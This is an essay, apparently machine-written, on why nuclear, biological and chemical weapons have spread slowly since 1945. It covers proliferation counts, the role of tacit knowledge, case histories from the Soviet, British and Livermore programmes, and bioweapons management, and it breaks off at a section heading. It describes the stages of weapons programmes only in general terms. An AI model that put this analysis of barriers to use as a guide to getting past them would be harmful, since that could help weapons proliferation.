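# Why mature weapons technologies remain hard to acquire

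## What has spread since 1945, and what has not?

Nuclear, biological and chemical weapons are old technologies. Armies used poison gas on a large scale in the First World War. The United States built and dropped the first atomic bombs in 1945, and several states ran large biological weapons programmes in the same decade. Universities now teach much of the science, and ordinary industry uses much of the equipment, but the weapons themselves have spread far more slowly. Few states have nuclear weapons, many programmes produced no weapons or finished years late, and terrorist groups have rarely made much progress. Political scientists, historians and sociologists have offered several explanations. Which of these is right also matters for artificial intelligence, because only some of the barriers they describe are gaps in knowledge, which AI might fill.

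Diffusion is the spread of access to a technology's devices and documents and to people trained in it. Capability is the proven ability to produce a working weapon and use it as intended. A state can have extensive access to a technology without having any capability.

Governments themselves were responsible for much of the spread of nuclear knowledge and technology. Under the Atoms for Peace programme, which President Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations in 1953, thousands of scientists from around the world learned nuclear science and went home. Many of them later worked on secret weapons programmes, according to a course text, Lumen Learning's *Nuclear Proliferation*. More sensitive technology also spread. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, cites a count of at least fourteen transfers between 1958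 and 2002 of weapons designs, or of the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium.

Nuclear weapons themselves have spread slowly. Kenneth Waltz, who argued for decades that more nuclear states might make the world safer, called their spread "glacial". *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* counts only two states that built a bomb in the late Cold War. Between the end of the Cold War and 2014, one more state acquired nuclear weapons and another gave them up.

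In a 1963 memo described by Knox and Squassoni (2021), the US Defense Department predicted eight new nuclear powers, for a total of twelve. Six have appeared since (China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea), over some forty years, so the forecast was not as far off as it can sound. The memo also listed what might hold states back: cost, lack of military need, legal restrictions, international repercussions, moral pressure, and the hope that the weapons would not spread. Only cost has much bearing on how hard the work is. The list omits the possibility that a government might want the bomb, pay for it and still fail to build it.

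### Counting the programmes

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, reviewed the known nuclear cases since the late 1930s to give researchers a common set of dates and classifications. Some thirty-one countries at least explored the possibility of a nuclear weapons programme, sixteen or seventeen launched one, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver.

The middle figure is uncertain because the paper's publishers give different numbers. Harvard's Belfer Center gives seventeen in its summary of Bleek. The co-publisher, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reprinted that summary eleven days after it first appeared, but its version gives sixteen. Someone changed the number, either in the reprint or later in the original, and neither publisher explains why. Eva Gudbergsdottir, writing for the Middlebury Institute, where Bleek was a professor, also gives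 sixteen and refers to the paper's introduction. Sixteen is therefore the better supported figure, though not certain.

Whether we count sixteen or seventeen programmes makes little difference. With sixteen, 52% of the countries that explored nuclear weapons launched a programme, and 63% of those that launched one got the bomb. With seventeen, the shares are 55% and 59%. Either way, ten of the thirty-one countries that explored nuclear weapons, or 32%, acquired them.

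Twenty-one countries looked into nuclear weapons and never acquired them. On the count of sixteen dedicated programmes, fifteen of those twenty-one dropped out before launching one, and six dropped out afterwards. Mismanagement of such programmes therefore cannot explain most of these cases. Governments that did launch one succeeded more often than not.

That success rate of about 60% is weak evidence of the odds for a poorer or less organised state, because the states that launched programmes were not a random sample of the world's governments. They include the United States and the Soviet Union, which had resources that hardly any other state could match. A success that took twenty years also counts the same as one that took four.

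Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which draws on Bleek's data, defines the categories used in the table. A country "considers" nuclear weapons if its leaders explore whether to try for them, or build up relevant abilities without a dedicated programme. It "pursues" them if it has an active programme to acquire them or to gain the ability to build them on short notice. It "possesses" them once it has a nuclear explosive that it can deliver, whether or not it has tested one. A government that only wanted the option of building a bomb, and got it, therefore counts as having pursued nuclear weapons without acquiring them, and it appears in the table the same way as one that tried to make a working weapon and failed.

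Other scholars classify some countries differently. Jo and Gartzke, who built a separate dataset, warn that undeclared programmes are often secret, with little clear information available. They do not count Australia, because its part in Britain's nuclear work in the 1950s was never an independent project, or Egypt, because its ambitions never turned into an actual programme. Both decisions are reasonable, but another scholar could defensibly have made the opposite ones. Bleek flags plausible alternatives like these case by case. With so few countries in the table, reclassifying two or three of them changes the percentages noticeably.

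Nuclear weapons have spread slowly since 1945. Ten states have acquired them, and nine have them now. South Africa, the only one of the ten to give them up, built about half a dozen and then dismantled them. Our World in Data's *Nuclear Weapons* lists the nine as Russia, the United States, China, France, the United Kingdom, Pakistan, India, Israel and North Korea. There have never been more than nine nuclear-armed states at one time. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet weapons on their soil when the Soviet Union broke up, but they never had operational control of them, so they are not counted.

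### From material to weapon

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing it takes an industry and is the longest and most expensive part of most weapons programmes. The programme then has to design a device, manufacture it to a demanding standard, gain some confidence that it will work, make it small and sturdy enough for an aircraft or missile, and keep it safe and under command for years. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, the historian Michael Aaron Dennis lists the requirements, though he calls the list incomplete: fissile material, physicists, chemists, computing power, processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, money, a test site, and institutions able to run a very large construction project. He adds that the finished weapons are fragile and that maintaining them costs millions or even billions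 of dollars a year.

A biological weapons programme starts with a disease-causing organism or a poison made by a living thing. The programme must produce it in quantity without losing the properties it was chosen for, keep it potent in storage, and deliver it to people in a state that still causes illness. It must then show that the whole sequence works outside the laboratory, while protecting its staff. Because living material changes and dies, one success is a less reliable sign that the next attempt will work than it would be with a machine part.

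Chemical weapons rely most heavily on ordinary industry. The starting materials often have civil uses, although some are now under export controls. A programme needs a plant that can make the poison in military quantities without poisoning its workers, storage that prevents spoilage and leaks, munitions to carry the poison, and troops who know how to use them. Even then, the weather can make the weapons ineffective. Still, it is easier to get from a civil chemical industry to a crude chemical weapon than from a civil nuclear industry to a crude nuclear one, and armies were already using chemical weapons more than a century ago.

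Biological and chemical weapons programmes are harder to count than nuclear ones. A vaccine or pesticide plant has a civilian purpose, which may well be its only one, and tests of biological or chemical weapons do not produce seismic waves that distant instruments can detect. This is one reason the figures scholars debate are mostly for nuclear programmes.

In all three cases, each stage produces only an input to the next. Enriched uranium must still be built into a bomb, and bacteria or nerve agent must still be turned into a weapon that an army can include in its plans. Even very able people have underestimated these later stages. Dennis recounts that theoreticians at the start of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build the bomb, assumed the device itself would be simple, and that some physicists told younger colleagues the problem would be solved once there was enough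 raw material. Building the device turned out to require new fields of research.

A programme with several stages can be likely to fail even when each stage is likely to succeed. If it has five stages, each with an independent 80% chance of success, its chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or about one in three. Real programmes can usually try again after a failure, which improves their odds and turns many failures into delays. But their stages also depend on one another, which makes success harder because a change of plan at one stage can force rework in all the others.

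### Knowledge, capacity and controls

A weapons programme needs both explicit knowledge, which people can put into words, formulas or drawings and therefore copy, and tacit knowledge, which they gain by practice and pass on mainly by working alongside others. The term "tacit knowledge" comes from the chemist Michael Polanyi, who summarised it as "we can know more than we can tell". He feared that governments would take over the planning of science, and argued that such personal knowledge could never belong to a state. Researchers who study weapons programmes now use the idea to ask what a state gets when it obtains a set of plans.

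Dennis illustrates this with the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator that Ernest Lawrence invented at Berkeley. Lawrence's group published many papers about the machine, but builders elsewhere often failed to get one running until someone who had worked at Berkeley joined them. Merle Tuve was among the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, and nobody was hiding anything from him, but when he decided to build a cyclotron in Washington, he hired a Berkeley graduate to make sure it would work.

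Dennis thinks a lack of tacit knowledge probably will not stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often in its early stages, spend more on trial and error, and take longer. If he is right, this lack explains why some programmes produced a bomb late much better than it explains why others never produced one.

To use an imported technology, an organisation also needs absorptive capacity, which is the skills, industry, money and institutions required to put it to use. Absorptive capacity is more general than tacit knowledge. An experienced centrifuge engineer has tacit knowledge of centrifuges, whereas a country with good machine shops, reliable suppliers and managers who are willing to hear bad news can absorb many different technologies. A government can hire the engineer in a month but may need a generation to build absorptive capacity.

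Outsiders also put up barriers through supply-side controls, which are export rules, inspections and other measures that restrict access to materials, equipment and knowledge. These date back to the Second World War, when, as Wellerstein recounts, Manhattan Project officials tried to secure the world's known uranium deposits, with a future Soviet bomb in mind. Modern controls are more elaborate. A report by the Congressional Research Service (2005) covers the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civil nuclear plants; the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting states agree on what to restrict; and several layers of American law. These controls work better on objects, such as fuel rods that an inspector can count, than on education, because no export rule can undo a physicist's training.

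### Where a technology can stall

Montgomery divides the spread of a technology into four stages and names the mechanisms that can delay it at each stage. His scheme covers any technology relevant to nuclear weapons, including machine tools as well as warhead designs.

| Stage | What happens | What can hold the technology up |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | New users gain access to the technology | Export controls, regulation, better monitoring, cyber security, sabotage |
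| Adoption | Users put it into production or widespread use | Missing tacit knowledge, the complexity of the technology, an unsuitable organisational setting, weak absorptive capacity |
| Integration | Users alter their existing systems to take it in, so that the parts of a programme work together | The complexity of the whole system, poor governance, a lack of manufacturing at home, weak strategic motivation |
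| Stabilisation | Other states act to contain the spread or roll it back | Stronger norms, confidence-building measures, arms control, ways of telling peaceful from military activity |

The two middle stages happen inside the country that wants the weapon, and Montgomery's view of them differs from that of people who worry mainly about access. Inventions usually travel as devices or written instructions, and both reflect assumptions about the place they came from. A design may assume, for example, that precision engineering is available locally. Where it is not, the design may fail to speed up a programme, and Montgomery argues that it can even set one back by committing it to a route it lacks the means to follow. At the integration stage, it may be very hard to switch a programme from one method of producing fissile material to another, even a better one, because everything else in the programme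 depends on the first.

The mechanisms also interact. Export controls and sabotage are most effective where a country cannot make its own parts, so weakness at the integration stage strengthens these outside measures. Technology that spreads can also help those trying to stop a weapons program. For example, software that speeds up work on centrifuge parts may be related to software that identifies likely centrifuge plants. Montgomery therefore looks at a technology's net effect over time, and he expects the net effect of newer technologies, including AI, to be small in either direction. This forecast extrapolates from earlier waves of technology and holds only if the new tools leave adoption and integration about as hard as the old ones did, which is disputed.

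With seventeen mechanisms and no ranking of them, the model can explain almost any disappointing programme after the event. It also places motivation at the third stage, as a reason why a state may adopt a technology and then do little with it. Montgomery's own examples suggest that motivation matters much earlier. He lists Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany as states that stayed at the exploration phase, and Brazil and Argentina as states that went only a limited way into pursuit. Several of these countries had some of the best engineers in the world, but each stopped largely because it lacked a clear reason to continue.

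### Difficulty, will or prevention

There are three competing explanations for the evidence. The first is that nuclear weapons are rare because they are hard to build, even once the science is widely known. The political scientist Jacques Hymans found that weapons projects begun since 1970 have taken much longer and failed more often than earlier ones, although the science was far better known by then. R. Scott Kemp challenges this explanation. He estimates that states working on their own with a simple type of centrifuge needed about two years on average to develop it.

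The second explanation is that most governments do not want the bomb enough. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) argue that only very powerful states, and weak states without an ironclad promise of protection from another state, have decided that the bomb is essential to their security. This fits the large early loss in Bleek's numbers well. But the theory covers only which states decide to build, and a state that decides to build may still fail.

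The third is outside prevention. Knox and Squassoni report that most observers credit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 with the central role in halting the spread of nuclear weapons. The treaty's effect is hard to judge, because the governments most willing to renounce the bomb may be the ones that never much wanted it. Studies of particular kinds of pressure provide better evidence. Bleek and Lorber (2013), in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s, and concluded that security guarantees make the states that receive them significantly less likely to seek nuclear weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* finds that states with civil nuclear power programmes, which provide much of the relevant training and equipment,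 were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons, and attributes this to political obstacles.

Difficulty, lack of will and outside measures are hard to separate because each affects the others. A security guarantee is an outside measure that changes what a government wants, and an export control is one that makes the job harder. A cabinet that expects twenty years of expense and a doubtful result may drop the idea because of the difficulty, but in the record this looks like a lack of will. Bleek's totals therefore can't be used to separate the three explanations, whichever middle figure one prefers.

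Individual cases can distinguish between the explanations better, because each explanation predicts a different pattern. If the main obstacle is a lack of will, a technically strong state that decides to build the bomb should get it fairly quickly. If the main obstacle is technical difficulty, programmes with determined leaders and plenty of money should still fail or run late, even when nobody outside is trying to stop them. If the main obstacle is outside pressure, programmes should stall when the pressure begins and resume when it lifts.

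The first of these predictions may yet be tested. Dalton (2026) observes that many of the states most likely to seek nuclear weapons today are allies under American protection, a sharp change from earlier decades, when the concern was North Korea, Iraq, Libya and Iran. Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea are named as countries with at least some public debate about acquiring them. These are rich industrial countries with high absorptive capacity, and until recently most people attributed their restraint to a lack of will. Evidence on the second prediction already exists in the records of programmes whose leaders plainly wanted the weapon and whose scientists had the documents.

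## Why are designs and written instructions not enough?

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, gave a courier for Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the bomb the Americans were about to test. Soviet physicists decided to copy it. They were among the best in Europe, and Stalin made their work a very high priority, yet they needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original.

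The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi think the delay was to be expected. They argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that making a nuclear weapon depends on tacit knowledge as well as plans. MacKenzie reprinted the article almost unchanged in *Knowing Machines* (1996), and most later writers on the subject, including Dennis, start from it.

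The argument starts from the difference between copying a text and copying a skill. Anyone can duplicate a blueprint for a tiny fraction of what it cost to draw up. But people with nobody to teach them a skill must develop it by trial and error, which in principle need not be easier the second time. They may also produce something slightly different, because they fill gaps in the instructions in their own way. If tacit knowledge matters, a programme with a stolen or inherited design should still be slow, and its copy should differ slightly from the original. If explicit knowledge is enough, a country with the design and the fissile material should have little left to do.

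MacKenzie and Spinardi looked for evidence in the history of Los Alamos, in interviews with weapons designers, and in the records of the countries that built the bomb later. They say that none of this evidence is conclusive on its own.

### What the physicists left out

By the spring of 1943, physicists understood much of the physics of the atomic bomb. The theoretician Robert Serber summarized it for the first recruits at Los Alamos in five lectures, which included the basic idea of the weapon. But the laboratory's founders had badly underestimated the remaining work. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who became its director, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps three younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the buildings, drawn up that autumn, allowed for 43 people, including five secretaries. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, was among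 those who thought that only the fissile material would be difficult, and he advised his friend Edward Teller not to bother joining.

Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Some of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium on the site. Most of the rest came from work that the physicists had taken for granted. They had expected to get some of the hardware from the Army or the Navy, but neither made anything suitable. They needed people who could cast, machine and measure unfamiliar materials, and they hired biologists, including an entomologist, who knew how to handle very small samples. In 1944 they discovered that plutonium from the new reactors differed from the tiny laboratory samples they had studied in a way that ruled out their planned plutonium bomb. The alternative design relied on a branch of physics that few of them knew well,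 and their early work on it was too formal and mathematical to be of much use. Much of the intuition they lacked came from Geoffrey Taylor, a British specialist with long experience of the field.

According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, Los Alamos changed as a result from something like a large university physics department into a complex organisation, where hundreds of people worked on narrow tasks that somebody else had to fit together.

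This is good evidence that a nuclear weapon takes far more than nuclear physics, but it is weaker evidence for tacit knowledge, as the two sociologists admit. The physicists may simply have lacked facts that metallurgists and engineers could have written down for them. What surprised them about plutonium was certainly such a fact, since anyone who knew it could pass it on in a sentence. Taylor's contribution looks more like tacit knowledge, because his colleagues could do the mathematics and still did not know what to expect from it.

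### What the designers said about judgement

The interviews are more direct evidence. MacKenzie and Spinardi asked nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories how designers work, without seeking classified information. By the late 1980s, designers had the world's fastest computers and simulation programs, called codes, of up to a million lines. Some found the work bureaucratic and even dull. One might therefore have expected that designers no longer needed personal skill.

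Designers did not trust the codes on their own. One designer estimated that they explained 95% of the physics at best, and sometimes only half. Designers considered a prediction of a weapon's explosive power "pretty good" if it came within 25% of the measured figure. They adjusted the codes to match nuclear test results, but even then a code could give the right answer for reasons nobody understood. Tests were too few and too expensive to settle every doubt, so designers also relied on what they called judgement, a feel for which parts of a calculation to believe and which small changes to a weapon would matter. One of them had tried to put this judgement into a classified textbook but gave up, saying it was "too dynamic."

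The factories needed that judgement too. A weapon has thousands of parts, and some inevitably get nicked or scratched during manufacture. Throwing away or fully testing every damaged part would have cost too much, and the drawings did not settle whether a defect mattered, so the factories reported defects to the laboratories and asked. In the late 1980s, designers at the Livermore laboratory in California were answering 150 to 200 of these queries a month for each weapon system.

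New designers learn by working with older ones, who check their calculations and criticise their proposals, sometimes brutally. One designer told an anthropologist that perhaps one proposal in twenty reached the test schedule, and that he had seen men in tears. Dennis estimates that it takes roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer. This agrees with the interviews, in which designers spoke of five years to become useful and up to ten to be fully trained. Dennis also says that the United States had only 50 such people even at the height of the Cold War. That is probably too low for the peak, though the interviews still suggest a group of fewer than 100. One interviewee gave a figure of 50 for the late 1980s and a maximum of 80 around 1976, while another counted about 70 at the two laboratories in the late 1980s.

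This testimony may be biased, because many designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and people whose jobs depend on tests have a strong incentive to say that computers cannot replace them. MacKenzie and Spinardi raise this objection themselves. They reply that even the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgement, and that the laboratories' computing experts never claimed their programs were enough, though they might have liked to. I would put more weight on another of their caveats. Almost everyone they interviewed had spent a career on compact, powerful, highly refined weapons, which small errors can ruin. A country that wants one large, crude bomb may need much less of this kind of skill.

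### Copying the bomb

The Soviet and British programmes are the best test of the thesis because both began by trying to reproduce a bomb that already worked. The table gives MacKenzie and Spinardi's approximate dates for the first five countries to test a nuclear weapon.

| Country | Start | First atomic test | Years taken | What it had from an earlier programme | Years from first atomic to first hydrogen bomb test |
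|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | Nothing to copy | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Fuchs's description and diagram | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Los Alamos veterans and a manual they wrote from memory | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known design | 8 |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | Soviet training and equipment, and some shredded but legible papers | 3 |

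Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet bomb design, already had a team working on its own ideas when Fuchs's documents reached him in the second half of 1945. He and his colleagues decided that copying the American bomb would be safer, and the bomb they built differed from it only in minor ways. When Khariton asked for 70 people to staff the first design centre, an official asked why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, and that his teams had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. They seem to have had less trouble with the physics than with the engineering. The scientists had little idea how to organise production, and the project had to bring in two senior engineers to take charge of it.

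Khariton had a reason to play down what the spies contributed, since crediting them meant less credit for his scientists. A team may also repeat a calculation without strictly needing to, because it has to consider that documents stolen from a rival may contain mistakes or have been planted. And the documents did save effort in one important way. Together with the official American history of the project, published in 1945, they gave the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once.

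Besides information, Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, some of them in central roles. When a 1946 American law ended the collaboration, they had to leave their written records behind, but they compiled a working manual from memory, hoping it would spare them "all the laborious Los Alamos work". Fuchs, who was now working for the British programme, was especially helpful because spying on the project had given him an outstanding memory of it.

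The manual saved the British little work. In November 1944, planners had expected all of British atomic research, including reactors, to need a staff of under 400. By the start of 1952 the programme had over 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers, and more than 1,000 of them were working on the weapon. The veterans could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but as a group they had not worked on every part of it, and knowing what a finished part should look like did not tell them how to make it. The British also changed the design because, unlike the Americans, they thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a fully assembled weapon. Solving that problem created others. Some serious difficulties were still unsolved in the last months before the test.

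Some of what slowed the British had little to do with tacit knowledge. They had to redo experiments because the numerical results, which were explicit knowledge, were in American filing cabinets. Other parts of the British government were reluctant to release skilled staff, and Britain had less money than the United States for producing fissile material.

That last problem affects every country in the table. Each had to produce its own fissile material as well as design a weapon, so the dates do not show how long the design would have taken if the material had been available from the start. The programmes also differed in urgency and funding. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore rightly refuse to draw any conclusion of the form "it takes so many years to design a nuclear weapon". The table does show that having a working design to copy did not make any programme faster than the original one,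 though it cannot show why.

The figures in the last column fit MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument less neatly. Three of the four later countries went from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had, although the hydrogen bomb is the more advanced weapon. The designers they interviewed were also more confident that explicit knowledge was enough for that step. They conclude that tacit knowledge may matter most for a country's first bomb. The step to a hydrogen bomb may also have been easier because each country by then had its own experienced organisation, which it had lacked the first time.

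### Livermore's two failures

In September 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore. Its staff could draw on the national stockpile of fissile material, and those with the right clearance could read everything Los Alamos had written, but few of the staff had designed a nuclear weapon before. The core of the staff was about forty people from the University of California at Berkeley, half of them physicists who had recently finished their doctorates.

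Livermore's first test, on 31 March 1953, released so little energy that the tower holding the device was still standing. The second test, eleven days later, also failed. The laboratory's first hydrogen bomb test, in April 1954, produced less than a tenth of the expected energy. Livermore had no success until March 1955.

Dennis treats this as an excellent example of what happens when able people have all the documents and none of the experience. It is a good example but a poor test. He also reports that Livermore's designers deliberately departed from Los Alamos's designs for their first two devices, and new designs can fail even when the designers are experienced. Personal relations also mattered. Los Alamos staff resented Teller, who had founded the rival laboratory, so the new designers could get the papers more easily than help from the people who had written them. That fits the tacit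 knowledge thesis rather well, although nobody can say how the tests would have gone if the two laboratories had been on better terms.

Livermore is also unusual because its first test failed. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could establish, the first tests of all the other countries' programmes succeeded. They accept that this counts against any strong claim that weapons design depends on local, personal knowledge, since some of these beginners should have failed if the skill were so hard to acquire. Part of the explanation may be that these programmes spent years preparing for a first test that had to succeed, whereas Livermore went from its opening to its first test in under seven months, using material that somebody else had made. If so, a programme without experience can still get a reliable result, but it needs more time.

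### Three physicists and a library

The strongest evidence against the thesis also comes from Livermore. In the spring of 1964, before China had tested its first bomb, the laboratory began the Nth Country Experiment, named for whichever country might get the bomb next. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the laboratory chose three physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and knew nothing about the inner workings of nuclear weapons. It wanted to know whether they could use only unclassified information to produce a credible design for a weapon that would give a small country real influence abroad.

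The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, as Livermore was then called, found that a government with limited resources could develop a credible nuclear weapon if it wanted one, according to a summary by the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. D. A. Dobson, D. N. Pipkorn and R. W. Selden wrote the main report, dated December 1966, according to a follow-up report by the laboratory. W. J. Frank, an experienced weapons designer who edited the official summary, told Dobson and Selden that their design was comparable to the Hiroshima bomb, according to *Nth Country Experiment* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

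This result seriously weakens the view that secrecy about the design keeps the bomb from spreading. None of the three had served an apprenticeship with a weapons designer or had the ten years of training that Dennis describes. The result is unlikely to have surprised MacKenzie and Spinardi, whose article mentions undergraduates who had drafted roughly feasible designs from public sources. Still, they claim that tacit knowledge plays an important role in design as well as in manufacture, and the experiment makes any strong form of the claim about design hard to maintain for a basic weapon.

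The three physicists' work is much weaker evidence about how hard it is to build a weapon, because they only had to produce a design on paper. They did not have to make fissile material, find machinists, build the device, make it fit an aircraft, or manage an organisation of thousands of people who did not yet know how to do their jobs. The British programme had more than 1,000 people working on its weapon when it was trying to build a design it already had. This difference in staffing gives a rough idea of how much of the work remains after the design is finished.

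No one tested the design either. The verdict rested on expert opinion, and most of the reasoning behind it is still secret because the government redacted large parts of the summary it released. The experts were probably right, but Livermore's designers had presumably also thought their own first two devices were credible before those devices failed in tests.

### Could the knowledge be lost?

If some of the knowledge exists only in people, it can be lost when they are gone. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that nuclear weapons could be "uninvented" in this way, hence the word "uninvention" in their title. They accept that the physics is in every university library, which is usually taken to mean that nobody can uninvent the bomb. But skills decay without practice, and if designers stopped designing for long enough, perhaps two generations, nobody would be left to teach new ones. A country that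 wanted nuclear weapons again would still have diagrams, instructions and perhaps old warheads in a museum, but it would have to reinvent much of the knowledge needed to use them. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare this to the work of archaeologists who have taught themselves to make Stone Age flint tools. Learning took the archaeologists a long time, and they cannot be sure that they make the tools the way the original toolmakers did.

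In the 1980s, the United States made a classified material, code-named Fogbank, for some of its warheads, and then stopped. When it needed more in the 2000s to refurbish old warheads, it found that it no longer knew how to make it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that the agency responsible had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The agency recovered the ability, but this took years and extra money, even though it had advantages that no new nuclear state would have, including warheads that contained the material. Lost tacit knowledge was only part of the problem, since better records might have saved some of the trouble.

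Designers also worry about losing their judgement in a way that would be harder to notice. The United States stopped testing for three years from 1958, and some senior staff left during that time. People who were there told MacKenzie and Spinardi that those who stayed, especially the younger ones, began to trust their computer programs too readily. When testing resumed, they found that they had seriously underestimated how ageing affected some weapons. In 1993, with another end to testing in sight, Los Alamos invited 22 of its leading current and former staff to discuss the laboratory's future. One of them suggested, with no recorded objection, that if the laboratories could not test, the country should consider giving up its ability to design and certify weapons altogether.

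The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons but kept its arsenal. Gusterson (2005) describes designers trying to train a new generation on simulations and using old test data to maintain weapons they could no longer detonate. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes a wider decline of the American weapons establishment in the 1990s. Senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, officers saw no future in a nuclear career, and the laboratories lost expertise. Critics complained of "erosion by design". The government then acted to reverse the decline, and could do so because most of the people and institutions were still there.

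Ritchie uses this history to broaden the idea of uninvention. A weapons establishment depends not only on skills but also on materials, institutions and a shared belief that the weapons are worth having. While these still exist, even separately, a government can put them back together. Rebuilding becomes very hard only once they have begun to disappear. Even then, he thinks, a disarmed state determined to rearm regardless of time and cost could probably do it.

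MacKenzie and Spinardi had made similar concessions. A country that rearmed would know that the bomb is possible, which the Americans of 1942 did not. It could also find some of the skills it needed in civil nuclear power and conventional weapons work. Their version of uninvention therefore also requires that fissile material be controlled and that governments no longer want the bomb. The loss of skill would slow rearmament, giving other countries more time in which they might notice it. This delay affects proposals for disarmed states to deter one another by being able to rearm quickly. Christopher Ford, in a paper quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus' *Can the Genie of Nuclear Knowledge Ever Be Put Back in the Bottle*, warns that former nuclear powers could find weapons design terribly hard to relearn after a long break. They might not be able to rearm as quickly as these proposals assume.

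### Slower, or stopped?

A programme that lacks tacit knowledge can acquire some of it by having its own people train abroad. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) found that nearly all the experts in successful nuclear states came from the state itself. In many cases, a good part of the first generation had trained abroad, some of them under Atoms for Peace, and then taught others at home. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Successful programmes almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its unemployed weapons scientists would move to countries that wanted the bomb, but there was no mass exodus. Dennis mentions what appears to be one of the exceptions to Carrigan's rule, a former Soviet weapons scientist who went to instruct the Iranians.

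If Carrigan is right, a government can acquire much of the general skill it needs by sending students abroad, provided that it starts early and has somewhere for them to work when they return. The students still have to learn the skills specific to weapons, but they have a large advantage over people who have only read about nuclear engineering.

This supports Dennis's conclusion that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" rather than a show stopper. He thinks a state will be difficult to stop if it has enough money and time, a civil nuclear power programme and a firm decision to build the bomb, and he gives North Korea as his example. The Soviet and British cases fit this view, since both countries had to redo a great deal of work but still had a bomb within five years.

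But all of these programmes eventually succeeded, so they can only show that the missing knowledge caused delay. A programme that it stopped altogether would not be in the table. The Soviet Union and Britain were also two of the strongest scientific countries in the world, and their governments kept paying until the problem was solved. The difficulty could also be smaller than these cases suggest. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by MacKenzie and Spinardi about their research, says that nothing they had found ruled out a crude device, put together fairly quickly by people willing to take short cuts. Every well-documented programme since 1945 had treated its first bomb as a step towards a larger arsenal, and so may have worked harder on it than a single crude weapon would require.

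Dennis's conclusion therefore holds best for a rich and patient state. In a poorer state, ministers may lose interest during a delay of five or ten years, rivals may find out about the program, and the few people who have learned the work may leave.

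## Why did large state biological weapons programmes fall short of their aims?

The Soviet Union and Britain took years to copy the atomic bomb, but the bombs they built worked. Large biological weapons programmes have a poorer record, although they needed no ingredient as hard to obtain as fissile material. The organisms exist in nature, and most of the equipment is also used in medicine and industry. Since the 1980s, many American officials have concluded from this that biological weapons must be easy to make, but even the richest programmes fell short of their aims.

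Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that a state can gather the information and experts it needs and still fail, because the outcome also depends on how it organises and manages their work. Her 2014 book of the same name develops the argument, drawing on interviews in the United States, Russia and Kazakhstan with veterans of the American and Soviet programmes, including scientists, technicians and managers.

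### People, teams and routines

In her account, a programme's tacit knowledge is spread across individuals, teams and the organisation itself. Individuals often do not realise they have it. People from different disciplines who work together for long enough develop a shared command of a problem that no single member has. If the team breaks up, each member leaves with a part of that knowledge, and the rest tends to disappear. The organisation's knowledge lies in its habits of reasoning, its customary ways of doing a job, and the arrangements by which one group passes its work to the next.

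A government that recruits a gifted microbiologist gets only that person's skill. The programme still has to build up shared knowledge within teams and across the organisation, keep it when people leave, and pass it on to new staff and sites. Living organisms make this harder because they react to their surroundings and to how people handle them, so problems keep arising that nobody has written about. Skill with one organism is also of limited use with another, so a programme that abandons its first choice may have to start learning again.

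Even eminent civilian scientists need time to learn weapons work. Hear This Idea's interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* describes Vector, an institute that the Soviet programme set up in Siberia in the 1970s. Its staff included some of the country's leading virologists, yet they spent about five years learning the work from teachers from an older weapons institute. Veterans of the American programme, who had no such teachers, told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley they needed about two decades before they felt they knew enough.

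"Knowing enough" is a vague standard, and people looking back on a career may exaggerate how hard the work was. But if the Americans were roughly right, their programme closed soon after its staff had mastered the job. Offensive work began in 1943, and President Nixon ended it in 1969 (Nolan, 2015, *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development*).

### The move to Stepnogorsk

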